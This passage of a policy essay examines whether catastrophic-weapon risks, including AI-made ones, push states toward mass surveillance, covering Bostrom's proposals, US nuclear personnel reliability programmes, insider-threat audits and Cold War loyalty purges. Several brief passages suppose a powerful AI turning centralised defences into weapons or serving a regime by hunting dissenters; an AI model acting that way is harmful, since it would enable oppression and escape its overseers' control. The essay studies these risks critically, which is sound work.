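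Bostrom's recommendation is weaker than his prediction. He says that the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers serious and well known, and the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance". He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials and checking the people who handle them.

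The paper predicts that governments will watch whole populations after weapons have destroyed cities, so it gives little support to the claim that they will do so merely because they fear AI-made weapons.

### States that refuse to watch their citizens

Such a system has to cover every country. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one lax state would endanger all the others, and attackers could move there to work. Bostrom would therefore treat a state that refused to monitor its people as delinquent, however well governed it was in other respects. Other states would press it hard to join, because their own surveillance would protect them much less until it did.

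Bostrom argues that strong global governance could make such a state comply, though he does not settle whether it would be desirable overall. In theory, a single dominant superpower could also force compliance. Mutual deterrence makes that harder, because if the United States and China could each do catastrophic harm to the other, neither could safely force the other to put tags on its citizens. They could still press weaker countries to do so, and they could threaten each other with retaliation for any attack that began on the other's soil. Bostrom does not make this last point, but the threat of retaliation would give a government a reason to watch its people beyond fear of the attack itself, even with no world authority above it.

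In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also calls universal surveillance unworkable in a world without a hegemon. He adds that a powerful AI could easily turn centralised defences into weapons.

Surveillance might also make war between states more likely. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, each side can destroy the other's arsenal by attacking first, and fear alone could start a war. A government that knew what every citizen was doing would still have that fear. The bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better surveillance could help rivals verify a disarmament treaty, much as Scher's inspections would. But Bostrom finds it equally plausible that, without a reliable way to settle disputes, stronger domestic control would make conflicts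 between states more dangerous.

A state might therefore tighten control over its population to prevent private attacks that could bring retaliation. That control could also make the state better equipped to fight, and its rival would have trouble telling whether it was preventing attacks or preparing for war. Deterrence could thus lead governments to adopt surveillance that might weaken deterrence.

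### How many people want mass destruction

Nobody has measured the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom argues that in a large enough population, someone will do almost anything, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, and that the first attack would give more people the idea. This is a good argument that the number is above zero, but it gives no basis for choosing between one person in a million (about 8,000 people worldwide) and one in a hundred million (about 80).

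Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. But both were organisations with leaders, money and recruits, which gave the police more to find than a loner would. Some of the other potential users he counts, such as extortionists, want something that a government could refuse or bargain over, so they may be deterrable.

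How much the uncertainty matters depends on the weapon. Eighty people with city-destroying bombs would cause terrible harm but wouldn't reach Bostrom's threshold for deaths unless each made many bombs, whereas just one person could pass it by releasing a pathogen that killed billions.

The policing might also make the residual grow. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković warns of a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so makes the world more vulnerable. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who loses faith in humanity after watching Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade.

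A novel is weak evidence about terrorists, and this one is mixed, since Ye's chief ally is an American billionaire whom radical environmentalism has turned against humanity. Ćirković also cites scholars of totalitarianism but doesn't estimate how many people surveillance would radicalise. On Bostrom's assumptions, doubling the residual would raise the overall risk only modestly, for the same reason that halving it would lower the risk only slightly. It would affect the police more, because with twice as many attempts they could miss only half as large a share without letting more attacks succeed.

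### Whether defences can catch up

A vulnerability closes once protection becomes good and cheap enough. Bostrom therefore favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, though he doubts that this would be enough if attack kept its advantage over defence. Buterin would put more effort into protecting potential victims, which he calls "armor the sheep", than into hunting attackers. Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, agrees that protection is preferable but says it is not always available. His example is murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because they cannot give everyone body armour.

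*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that if advanced AI spreads to rogue actors, defenders have to block each offensive technology separately. Effective vaccines, for example, would not protect against a new kind of bomb.

Still, defences need not be perfect to reduce the pressure for surveillance, because the 99.99 per cent requirement applies to all the safeguards together. Suppose that screening of DNA orders, vetting of laboratory staff, air filters and ordinary police work each stopped 90 per cent of the attempts that got past the others. Only one attempt in 10,000 would succeed, and none of these measures would require anything like a Panopticon. The figures are invented, and some attackers would get past several safeguards for the same reason. But for biological weapons, combining safeguards seems a better place to start than universal monitoring, though it offers much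 less against easy nukes.

Earlier warning of dangerous technologies would help too. Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look random, when researchers could map which technologies lead to which others and identify some catastrophic ones before anyone invents them. A good map might let governments control a few lines of research and leave everyone else alone. But it might also show attackers where to look, and Bostrom notes that assessing a risk can create dangerous information.

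### Privacy, capture and structured transparency

Some philosophers deny that privacy is a moral barrier. In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu argue that people have no moral right to stop others from learning true things about them. They reason that if merely knowing private facts violated a right, the idea of an all-knowing, morally perfect God would be contradictory, and they think it plainly isn't.

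This is a weaker defence of state surveillance than it first appears. Persson and Savulescu accept that the way someone gathers or uses information can violate rights, and they support some legal protection. Hardly anyone would follow a stranger for weeks without planning to act on what they learned, so a state may ban stalking to prevent those acts, just as it may restrict guns although merely owning one wrongs nobody. The same reasoning supports strict limits on a government that follows everyone all the time. The God they describe is harmless because it is perfect and never needs improper means, which isn't true of any police force.

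The danger is that the wrong people will control the system. Bostrom notes that the plotters of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. A faction that seized a Panopticon could find nearly everyone who resisted it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI could search vast amounts of data for dissenters, and that a regime could rely on AI supporters whose loyalty never wavered. Earlier dictatorships had to worry about the loyalty of the people who did this work.

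Bostrom argues that clear evidence of a black ball might come only hours or days ahead, while a reliable system would take years to build. States might therefore build the system before they have that evidence and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle. But he suggests that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a crisis. That is possible, though if no black ball ever appeared, the public would have accepted the danger without benefiting from it.

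To reduce the risk of surveillance being abused, Bostrom proposes "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and faces removed where possible. In one variant, the software sends an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens and passes it to the authorities only if at least ten vote for an investigation. This would stop a lone officer from spying on a former spouse. It would protect an unpopular minority less well, since ten hostile citizens would be enough to refer a clip to the authorities. The requirement for several permissions would also fail if one government came to control all the parties.

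Nielsen is more hopeful and asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. Apple knows far more about its customers than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done them much less harm. Most surveillance agencies have developed with little outside oversight and have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives, so many designs are untried, though Nielsen does not offer a finished one.

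*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories. An AI could check a conversation for signs of a weapon and report only what it had been told to look for. Governments could then prevent plots without keeping files on everybody. But they would still decide what the monitors looked for, and a later government could add strikes or protests to the list without installing new cameras.

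## Vetting the people who handle nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

Outside Bostrom's thought experiment, a private person who wanted a nuclear weapon would have to steal one, or steal the plutonium or enriched uranium to make it. The United States has therefore concentrated on the soldiers, sailors and civilians whose jobs give them access to weapons or dangerous materials. Its main tool is a personnel reliability programme, which screens them continuously.

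### The siege at RAF Sculthorpe

In 1958 Leander Cunningham, an American master sergeant, took a pistol into a building at RAF Sculthorpe, a base in Norfolk, England, used by the US Air Force. The Independent reported that Cunningham, who was said to be under stress, threatened to fire it inside a bomb store and surrendered after eight hours.

Prime Minister Harold Macmillan gave Parliament a milder account four years later (Hansard, 1962). He said that the sergeant had threatened suicide, and that the building contained some explosive but no fissionable material, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. The MPs Tom Driberg and Michael Foot replied that American officials had just contradicted the government. Driberg said those officials had admitted that a nuclear device was involved. In both accounts, a serviceman with a gun seemed ready to die close to explosives, and threatening to punish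 him would have been useless.

The Air Force was already worried about such people. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, by the Stanford physician Herbert Abrams (1986), describes a group of psychologists, psychiatrists and accident specialists that the Air Force engaged in 1957 and 1958. The group concluded that good screening might make an unauthorised launch less likely but could never rule one out. The psychologist Eli Flyer also worked on the problem for the Air Force. In the 1960s, the armed forces adopted what became the Personnel Reliability Program.

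Deterrence had created much of the danger, because a country needs weapons it can fire quickly to discourage a surprise attack, and that puts many fairly junior people next to usable weapons. In October 1961 Sandia, a weapons laboratory, listed deliberate unauthorised use among its concerns about new weapons that the military often kept on high alert, according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

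An unauthorised launch could also have started a war. Abrams thought that in calm times a government could explain even an accidental launch at a rival's city, but that in a crisis the rival might respond before it received an explanation. This is the fear of retaliation for an act that the leaders never ordered, though here the act would have come from the government's own forces rather than from the public.

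### How the programme works

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) sets out the current rules, which cover two kinds of post. People in "critical" posts, such as missile crews, bomber pilots and submarine commanders, have both access to weapons and the technical knowledge to misuse them. People in "controlled" posts, such as crane operators and many of the guards, have access but lack that knowledge. The programme does not cover cooks and clerks without access. Commanders must keep the number of posts to a minimum and review the list every year.

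Before anyone starts work, a certifying official, often the unit's commander, reads the person's security investigation, personnel file and medical assessment, then interviews them. Everyone takes drug tests, and people in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests. Candidates must show emotional stability, sound judgement, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

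The official must then keep observing them, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. Members of the programme must agree to let officials see records of their lives on and off duty, including medical, mental health, police, employment and credit records. They must also report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might make someone unreliable.

When a problem might be temporary, such as the use of a strong medicine or a family crisis, the official can suspend someone for up to three months and extend the suspension to a year. Suspension doesn't begin the process of removal. A person who no longer meets the standards loses certification, which the manual calls decertification. The official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the decision.

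ClearanceJobs, a website for people with security clearances, lists the grounds for compulsory removal. Most are specific, such as drug dealing or ever having taken a drug that can cause flashbacks, but one is that the certifying official has lost confidence in the person. The Army and Navy let the person submit a written rebuttal, while the Air Force only lets them ask a higher authority to reconsider.

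The manual does protect some confidences. A victim of sexual assault can make a restricted report, and if the assault affects their work, the doctor can recommend suspension without telling the commander why.

### Who lost certification

Abrams collected the Pentagon's annual figures in a later study, Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*. Here is every third year:

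| Year | People in the programme | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

From 1975 to 1990 the services decertified 66,133 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of them and alcohol for about 10 per cent. Another 20 per cent had mental, physical or character traits that officials thought would make them unreliable. Courts-martial, serious convictions and contempt for authority accounted for 16 per cent, poor attitude or motivation for 15 per cent, and negligence for 8 per cent.

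Abrams attributes most of the fall in the removal rate to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. This suggests that monitoring can change behaviour as well as detect it. But drug use also fell in the rest of the armed forces, which had the same policy, so the reliability programme itself may have contributed little to the decline.

The 1990 figure doesn't support Abrams's further conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. The 1,900 lost certification over a whole year, and many were negligent or unmotivated rather than unstable. But the figure leaves out everyone the programme missed.

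Hardly any of these people can have been planning to misuse a weapon. If ten of the 66,133 were, the services removed about 6,600 others for each plotter. The armed forces could accept that because most of the others had real faults as nuclear workers, and because those removed were usually just moved to a different job. The same removal rate would be intolerable outside a workplace. It averaged about 4.5 per cent a year from 1975 to 1984, which in a country of 60 million would mean 2.7 million people a year.

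### What colleagues did not report

In 1990 the Bangor submarine base in Washington state had about 5,000 servicemen. The 1,024 in the programme handled about 1,700 nuclear weapons. Abrams describes four violent episodes over the previous year, each involving a man who had held certification. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower. That July a missile technician suffocated an elderly couple, and in August police arrested a former commander at the base for stabbing two people to death. According to the official account, another technician, Shyam Drizpaul, killed two crewmates, a shop assistant and then himself in January 1990. A lawyer for his family disputed that account.

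Two of the four had given plenty of warning. The Marine had talked about suicide for weeks and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. Drizpaul drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin. People around them knew, but nobody told the officials who could have removed them. Screening at Bangor missed dangerous people, but none of the four tried to use a nuclear weapon, and these cases don't show how close any of them came to causing a nuclear disaster.

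Commanders sometimes did not act on what they knew about their personnel. In 1969 an Air Force major testified to keeping three guards with dangerous psychiatric problems at work because the unit was short of staff. In an Army missile battalion, two drug dealers told investigators that 125 others in the unit used drugs. Twenty-three of the 125 were in the programme, and they stayed in it for lack of hard evidence.

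Vetting still misses misconduct that friends keep secret. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force troops guarding nuclear missiles used LSD, records show* (2018) describes a drug ring at a missile base in Wyoming that went unnoticed for months. Investigators uncovered it in March 2016 only because one airman slipped up on social media. The Air Force disciplined 14 people, though it accused none of them of taking drugs on duty. A strict drug ban is also hard to enforce among young recruits. When the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps* appeared, between 14 and 20 per cent of Americans in their twenties reported recent illegal drug use in federal surveys.

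The programme failed in a different way with John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who belonged to it and served on a missile submarine. He led a ring that sold secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968. A commander has nothing to report about a spy who stays sober, does the job well and seems cheerful.

### Locks and two-person rules

Because no one can judge character reliably, the armed forces also added safeguards so that misjudging one person would not be enough to let a weapon be misused. Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or carry out a critical step without a second qualified person. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming the weapon without a code from a higher authority.

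The two-person rule helps so much because two people willing to misuse a weapon are unlikely to be paired together. From 1975 to 1984 the programme covered about 112,000 people on average. If one in 10,000 were willing, that would be about 11 people. If everyone were paired at random, the chance that both members of a given pair were willing would be one in 100 million, and the chance of even one such pair among the 56,000 would be about one in 1,800.

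In practice, pairs are not random, because a plotter can recruit a friend or deceive or threaten a partner. The economist Lloyd Dumas (2001) warns that giving a task to a group does not by itself protect against error, illness or malice. The Pentagon's manual addresses one version of the problem by forbidding officials to pair two people with incomplete background checks.

In the 1980s, launching land-based missiles took four officers in two separate underground capsules, and officers in any other capsule in the squadron could send a command to stop the launch. Submarines depended more on trust, because their missiles had no coded locks and the captain and several officers were physically able to launch them without permission. The Navy said that at least 30 of the crew would have to take part, though others put the number lower.

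These protections were weakest in a crisis. Abrams expected commanders to hand out the codes for short-range weapons early, to save time if an order came. By 1991 the Pentagon also described the screening as a peacetime programme that might be impractical in war. Unvetted people could then have had unlocked weapons when a rival was most likely to misread an unauthorised shot.

*A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) finds that no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, despite many close calls, and that nobody had launched one without authority. Nobody can say how much of this is due to vetting. The locks alone may have stopped some attempts, and perhaps very few people ever wanted to try.

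### The Energy Department's insiders

The US Department of Energy, which builds and maintains the warheads, runs a Human Reliability Program similar to the military one, with continuous checks for mental illness, drug use and anything else that might impair judgement. Statistics from an earlier version of the program were very different from the Pentagon's. *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001), a study by the Oak Ridge research institute ORISE, reports that from 1992 to 2000, doubts about loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability generally caused less than 5 per cent of each year's removals. Most of the other people removed had retired, changed jobs or run into delays with paperwork.

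In 2014 the Energy Department added a programme against insider threats, in which someone with authorised access misuses, steals or releases what they can reach. President Obama had ordered all federal agencies to create one after an Army intelligence analyst leaked classified files. The order was mainly about computer networks, but the department extended it to buildings, equipment, staff and nuclear material. By 2022 the department had over 13,000 employees and more than 120,000 contractor staff, all of whom counted as insiders.

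*Nuclear Security* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that the programme still failed to meet seven of 26 minimum standards after more than eight years. The programme did not monitor every classified network, and officials did not know how many stand-alone classified networks there were. Outside reviewers had made about 50 findings and recommendations. Reviewers from NASA, whom the department was paying for help, left early because so little had changed.

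Two of the unmet standards were meant to protect staff. The department did not regularly review whether the programme respected privacy and civil liberties, and it did not make sure that the people running it knew the relevant law. Meanwhile, it planned to extend monitoring to all its unclassified networks by 2027. Surveillance was therefore spreading from people with access to warheads to people who used office computers before the department had put all the safeguards in place, though it was still limited to a workforce.

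The department reported about 250 insider incidents in 2017 and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were unintentional, such as sending classified information over an ordinary network. A programme justified by the threat of sabotage may deal mostly with carelessness, which can still be worth preventing.

### How other nuclear powers chose their people

Deterrence gave every nuclear power a reason to worry about insiders, but it evidently did not determine how closely they were watched, because states under the same nuclear threat made different choices. When Abrams compared them in 1991, France gave its nuclear personnel a security investigation, a medical examination and a written psychological test, and examined them again twice a year. Britain gave its nuclear personnel only the normal checks on fitness for military service, and had no coded locks on its weapons.

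The communist powers gave more weight to recruits' politics. The Soviet Union wanted recruits with "sound" political backgrounds and gave most of the sensitive posts to ethnic Russians, who were barely half the population. China examined political reliability and favoured recruits from the countryside, whom it considered more orthodox. It also kept warheads off its missiles, so that any crew, loyal or not, would have needed two hours to prepare a launch.

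Abrams doubted whether new nuclear states, of which Pakistan was probably already one, would have locks and two-person rules. Pakistan created its own reliability programme in the 2000s under the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages its arsenal. It had good reason to, since a retired nuclear scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had met Osama bin Laden in 2001, and Abdul Qadeer Khan, a founder of the country's nuclear programme, confessed in 2004 to passing nuclear technology abroad. Pakistan's checks resemble the American ones but pay particular attention to religious extremism. This focus is sensible, but it requires officials to decide when a colleague's piety has become dangerous.

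### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The spores killed five people and made at least 17 others ill. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins committed suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the evidence.

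The psychiatrist Ron Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, suggests several possible motives for the anthrax attacks that the FBI attributed to Ivins, including a wish to regain status at the laboratory, to draw attention to the danger of biological attacks, and to profit from a share in a vaccine patent. Ivins's mental and physical health was deteriorating, and he lost access to the anthrax laboratory after a number of safety violations, years too late to prevent the attacks if the FBI was right.

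Pathogens are harder to guard than warheads. An inspector can count bombs and weigh plutonium, but a scientist can grow a new stock of bacteria from a sample so small that nobody would notice it was gone. A second person in the room may not know whether a colleague is doing an experiment or preparing a crime. Missiles also have locks. The case for judging character is therefore stronger for these scientists than for missile officers.

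Even so, in 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a national reliability programme for people who work with dangerous pathogens. It concluded that the burden on research was not justified, because there was too little evidence that such a programme would stop a malicious insider. These workers already had to pass an FBI check for criminal convictions and other disqualifying facts. The board preferred to improve the existing system and encourage scientists to take more responsibility for security in their laboratories.

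The government took a middle course. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the most dangerous agents, and regulations issued in 2012 placed anthrax, Ebola and several others in a top tier. Laboratories that held these agents had to assess whether staff were suitable before giving them access, keep assessing them afterwards, and set up ways for people to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. These are the main elements of a reliability programme, but each laboratory designed its own and the rules covered only a short list of agents. The cause was plainly fear of another attack, and no foreign government had threatened to punish the United States for the letters its own scientist had posted.

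### Illness, opinion and the careful infiltrator

Critics of reliability screening can cite Walker as evidence that it catches the wrong people, since someone who asks for help with depression may lose a valued post while a disciplined spy keeps one. The risk of losing a post also gives people a reason to hide illness. Abrams found that some officers avoided giving mental illness as the reason for a transfer because of the stigma, and that doctors screening candidates might never see their psychiatric records because clinics kept these separately for confidentiality.

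People are less often removed for their opinions, at least officially. The reliability manual has no separate test for foreign ties or outside activities, though the security clearance every member needs covers both, as federal loyalty checks did in the early Cold War. But more than 10,000 of the removals Abrams counted were for poor attitude or motivation. Some of these people were probably bored or lazy and others may have had doubts about nuclear weapons, but the published totals do not separate them.

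Vetting programmes are under pressure to examine people's beliefs more closely. The Stimson Center's *The Threat from Within* (2023) argues that American nuclear security has looked for foreign enemies and neglected violent extremists at home, including neo-Nazi groups that hope to bring down society with nuclear weapons. A guard who belonged to such a group would clearly be a danger, but it is harder to say what an employer should do about one who only reads its propaganda. A programme that relies on colleagues' reports will also receive many about people whose politics their colleagues dislike.

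The best reply is that, according to Schouten, insiders who turn against their employer after joining are thought to be more common than those who join to do harm. Continued observation can catch a decline that no initial interview could have predicted, and offering help early may prevent one. Despite all the criticisms, Abrams wanted more systematic monitoring by outside psychiatrists, and considered everyday inefficiency from illness and drinking a bigger problem than one man running amok with a missile.

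Schouten also cites a case in which a federal insider threat programme probably led to the arrest of Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant who was planning mass murder for far-right motives. The case shows that watching employees can sometimes uncover a plotter whom nobody was looking for. However, Hasson did not handle nuclear weapons, and one case cannot show how often such programmes work.

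### Why the vetting stayed inside the fence

American nuclear vetting never grew into surveillance of the public, mainly because guarding a few places was enough. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, and the people who can reach them are easy to list. Even at Bangor, four out of five servicemen were outside the programme. The number of people under observation fell from almost 120,000 in 1975 to 66,510 in 1990, which Abrams attributes mostly to fewer weapons, fewer storage sites and automated alarms that replaced guards. The Air Force had about 53,000 people in the programme at the end of 1984 and 12,000 in 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*.

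Consent also helped justify the vetting, since civilians who do not want a commander to see their medical and credit records can work somewhere else. Soldiers have less choice, because the rules let military doctors disclose their health information without permission. Members of the public cannot opt out by changing jobs, so this kind of consent could never justify the same scrutiny of a whole population.

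Monitoring also burdened the people who did it. Commanders had to replace any technician they removed, and bases had to keep up with the paperwork. An earlier GAO audit found that the services had changed their reliability programmes to reduce the administrative burden. That burden made commanders reluctant to expand the programme, but it also tempted some of them to keep people they should have removed. A police force that monitors the public has no such reason to limit its number of suspects.

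Employers could vet the staff of AI companies in much the same way, but a thief could copy stolen model weights far more easily than make more plutonium. Plutonium itself might not have stayed scarce, because in the 1970s the nuclear industry planned to use it as an ordinary commercial fuel. That would have subjected many more civilian workers to security checks.

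## Loyalty checks and surveillance of dissent in the nuclear Cold War

Decades before the nuclear industry planned to make plutonium an everyday fuel, the United States was checking the loyalty of millions of workers whose jobs did not involve nuclear weapons. The Cold War is the closest historical test of whether mutual deterrence leads states to control their own people more tightly, because the American and Soviet governments lived for decades under the threat of nuclear destruction and both watched their populations. If deterrence caused this surveillance, it should have increased as each side became able to destroy the other.

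### Screening the federal workforce

In March 1947, two years before the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb, President Truman ordered a check on the loyalty of every civilian federal employee and applicant. According to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*, Truman at first resisted the idea as a threat to civil liberties. But fear of communism was growing, and the Republicans had just won control of Congress.

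According to Rackow's *The Federal Loyalty Program* (1961), the Civil Service Commission screened applicants and each agency screened its own staff. If they found anything suspicious, the FBI investigated fully, and one of about 150 loyalty boards heard the case. Accused employees could bring a lawyer and witnesses and appeal to a central review board. They often could not find out who had accused them, and sometimes the board did not know either.

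The boards could consider membership of any organisation that the Attorney General had put on a list of suspect groups without giving it a hearing. Taking part in a protest or a strike could also be grounds for investigation, so the programme reached lawful dissent from the beginning. FBI headquarters did tell its agents that "there is a distinction between Liberalism and Communism", as the National Archives' *Classification 121* records, but at times it also told them to report "loose morals".

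From 1947 to 1956 the government screened more than five million people. An estimated 2,700 were dismissed and 12,000 resigned. That is about one dismissal for every 1,850 people screened, or one departure for every 340 if all the resignations are counted. The screening of nuclear weapons crews removed a far larger share, but mostly for faults relevant to the job. Clerks dismissed for disloyalty had often done nothing more than join a suspect organisation, and they would have trouble finding another employer. A historian quoted by the Truman Library judged that the programme had a chilling effect on many more employees than it dismissed.

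According to an early tally in Time's *Some Were Disloyal*, the loyalty boards had judged 59 people disloyal, while 883 had resigned rather than face a hearing. Another 44 had mistakenly come under suspicion, only because they had the same names as suspected subversives who didn't work for the government.

The boards are not known to have exposed a single spy. They may have discouraged some from applying, which nobody can measure.

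### Atomic spies and the Korean War

The fear of spies had a real basis. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. American codebreakers reading old Soviet telegrams led investigators to him, and he confessed in Britain in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. The investigation that followed led to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953.

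In August 1950, two months after the Korean War began, Congress passed a law that let the heads of 11 sensitive agencies suspend staff without a hearing. Loyalty boards had needed reasonable grounds to believe that someone was disloyal, but in 1951 Truman lowered the standard of proof to a "reasonable doubt" about their loyalty. Rackow gives the example of John Service, a diplomat whom the State Department had cleared four times between 1945 and 1949. The central review board re-examined his case under the new standard and found a reasonable doubt, and Service lost his job.

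Atomic espionage gave the US government a strong reason, separate from deterrence, to vet people. A country that wants to keep a weapon to itself has to worry about spies even if no rival can retaliate. The secrets of the first bombs were most valuable while the United States still had a monopoly. If AI follows this pattern, the freedom of people who work on it may be most at risk during a race to be first. A stable balance between rivals might reduce that risk somewhat, though model weights would still be worth stealing as long as one side was ahead.

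President Eisenhower went further in 1953. His order extended the power of summary suspension to every agency, abolished the central appeal board and replaced the test of loyalty with a much broader test of "security". Heavy drinking, mental illness and what the order called "sexual perversion", which mainly meant homosexuality, became grounds for removal. One justification was that a foreign intelligence service might blackmail such people.

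The administration then boasted about how many security risks it had removed, and let the public assume that they were subversives. Reporters and Democrats in Congress asked for details. Of the 2,727 people who had left by the end of 1953, only 429 had anything in their files about subversive associations, and the head of the Civil Service Commission did not know whether any of the 429 was a Communist. *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, gives a later count of 8,008 security risks removed, of whom 5,912 had left for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

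The checks could also punish scientists for their advice. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission refused to restore the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The main charges concerned his truthfulness and his Communist friends, but a majority of the hearing board also found his opposition to the hydrogen bomb "disturbing".

Few of the people checked had anything to do with nuclear weapons. Rackow quotes mid-1950s figures of 2.3 million federal employees, nearly 3 million employees of military contractors, and 800,000 seamen and dockworkers. Altogether, the programmes covered about 6.2 million people, or roughly one American worker in ten. Only about 80,000 of them were in the Atomic Energy Commission's programme. If the bomb had been the main reason for the checks, the government could have checked only those 80,000.

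Loyalty checks also predate the bomb. The civil service dismissed 660 people on loyalty grounds during the First World War. From 1938 Congressman Martin Dies chaired a House committee that treated liberals and Communists as much the same. He later sent the Attorney General a list of 1,121 supposedly disloyal people, two of whom the government dismissed.

### COINTELPRO and the Church Committee

Public dismissals were declining by 1956, when the FBI started COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"), a secret programme to disrupt political groups as well as watch them. It first targeted the Communist Party and later added the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, black nationalists, and the student-led New Left. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, persuaded employers to fire people and provoked quarrels between groups. In 1964 the FBI sent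 Martin Luther King recordings from hidden microphones with a letter that King understood as a suggestion to commit suicide.

A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated this in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) describes programmes whose stated aims were to protect national security and prevent violence. FBI witnesses admitted that many of the targets were nonviolent and that most had no connection with a foreign power. The FBI had chosen some of them because it thought they had the "potential" for violence. Preventive policing turned into the policing of opinion, much as we would expect from the argument about AI, although nobody involved had a weapon of mass destruction.

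Some of the targets were dangerous. Klan members murdered civil rights workers, and public demand for the FBI to act was strong. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reports that the FBI opened more than 500,000 investigations of suspected subversives between 1960 and 1974. But prosecutors had not charged anyone since 1957 under the laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government.

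According to an article published by the CIA, President Johnson could not believe that so many young Americans would oppose the Vietnam War without foreign help, and in August 1967 he told the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to find the connection. The Army kept files on about 100,000 civilians. The NSA collected private telegrams in a project called SHAMROCK, one of several projects unknown to the public until the committee investigated, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office.

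The FBI's list of people to arrest in a national emergency, which at one point contained at least 26,000 names, did have a clear connection with preparations for a major war. A government that expected a nuclear attack might well want to detain suspected saboteurs quickly. But the FBI had started its first such list around the beginning of the Second World War, and in 1971, when both superpowers could destroy each other, Congress repealed the 1950 law that authorised emergency detention.

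These programmes were hard to stop. According to the Church Committee's *Domestic Intelligence in the Cold War Era*, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover had said the intelligence system built for the Second World War could be "discontinued or very materially curtailed" once the emergency was over. This did not happen. COINTELPRO ended in April 1971, a month after burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers. In 1976 the Attorney General issued guidelines that limited domestic security investigations, and in 1978 Congress required warrants for national security wiretaps inside the country. The limits lasted for years, though officials loosened some after the attacks of 2001.

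### Closed cities and Sakharov

The Soviet Union, by contrast, housed many of its nuclear workers in closed cities. In 1946 it began turning Sarov, a small town about 400 kilometres east of Moscow, into a weapons laboratory called Arzamas-16. Officials took the town off maps and surrounded it with fences and guards. The country eventually had ten such nuclear cities, with several hundred thousand residents in total. In the early years many residents could not leave even for a holiday, but they had better food and housing than most Soviet citizens.

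The United States also built closed towns, at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. It opened Oak Ridge to the public in 1949 and Los Alamos in 1957, while keeping the laboratories secure. Both countries had secrets to protect and a nuclear rival to fear, but only the Soviet Union kept whole cities closed, and Sarov is still closed today.

Working on the bomb could also protect people. The historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that in 1949 Soviet authorities cancelled a conference meant to purge physics of "idealist" theories such as relativity. Stalin reportedly told his security chief to leave the physicists in peace, since the state could always shoot them later.

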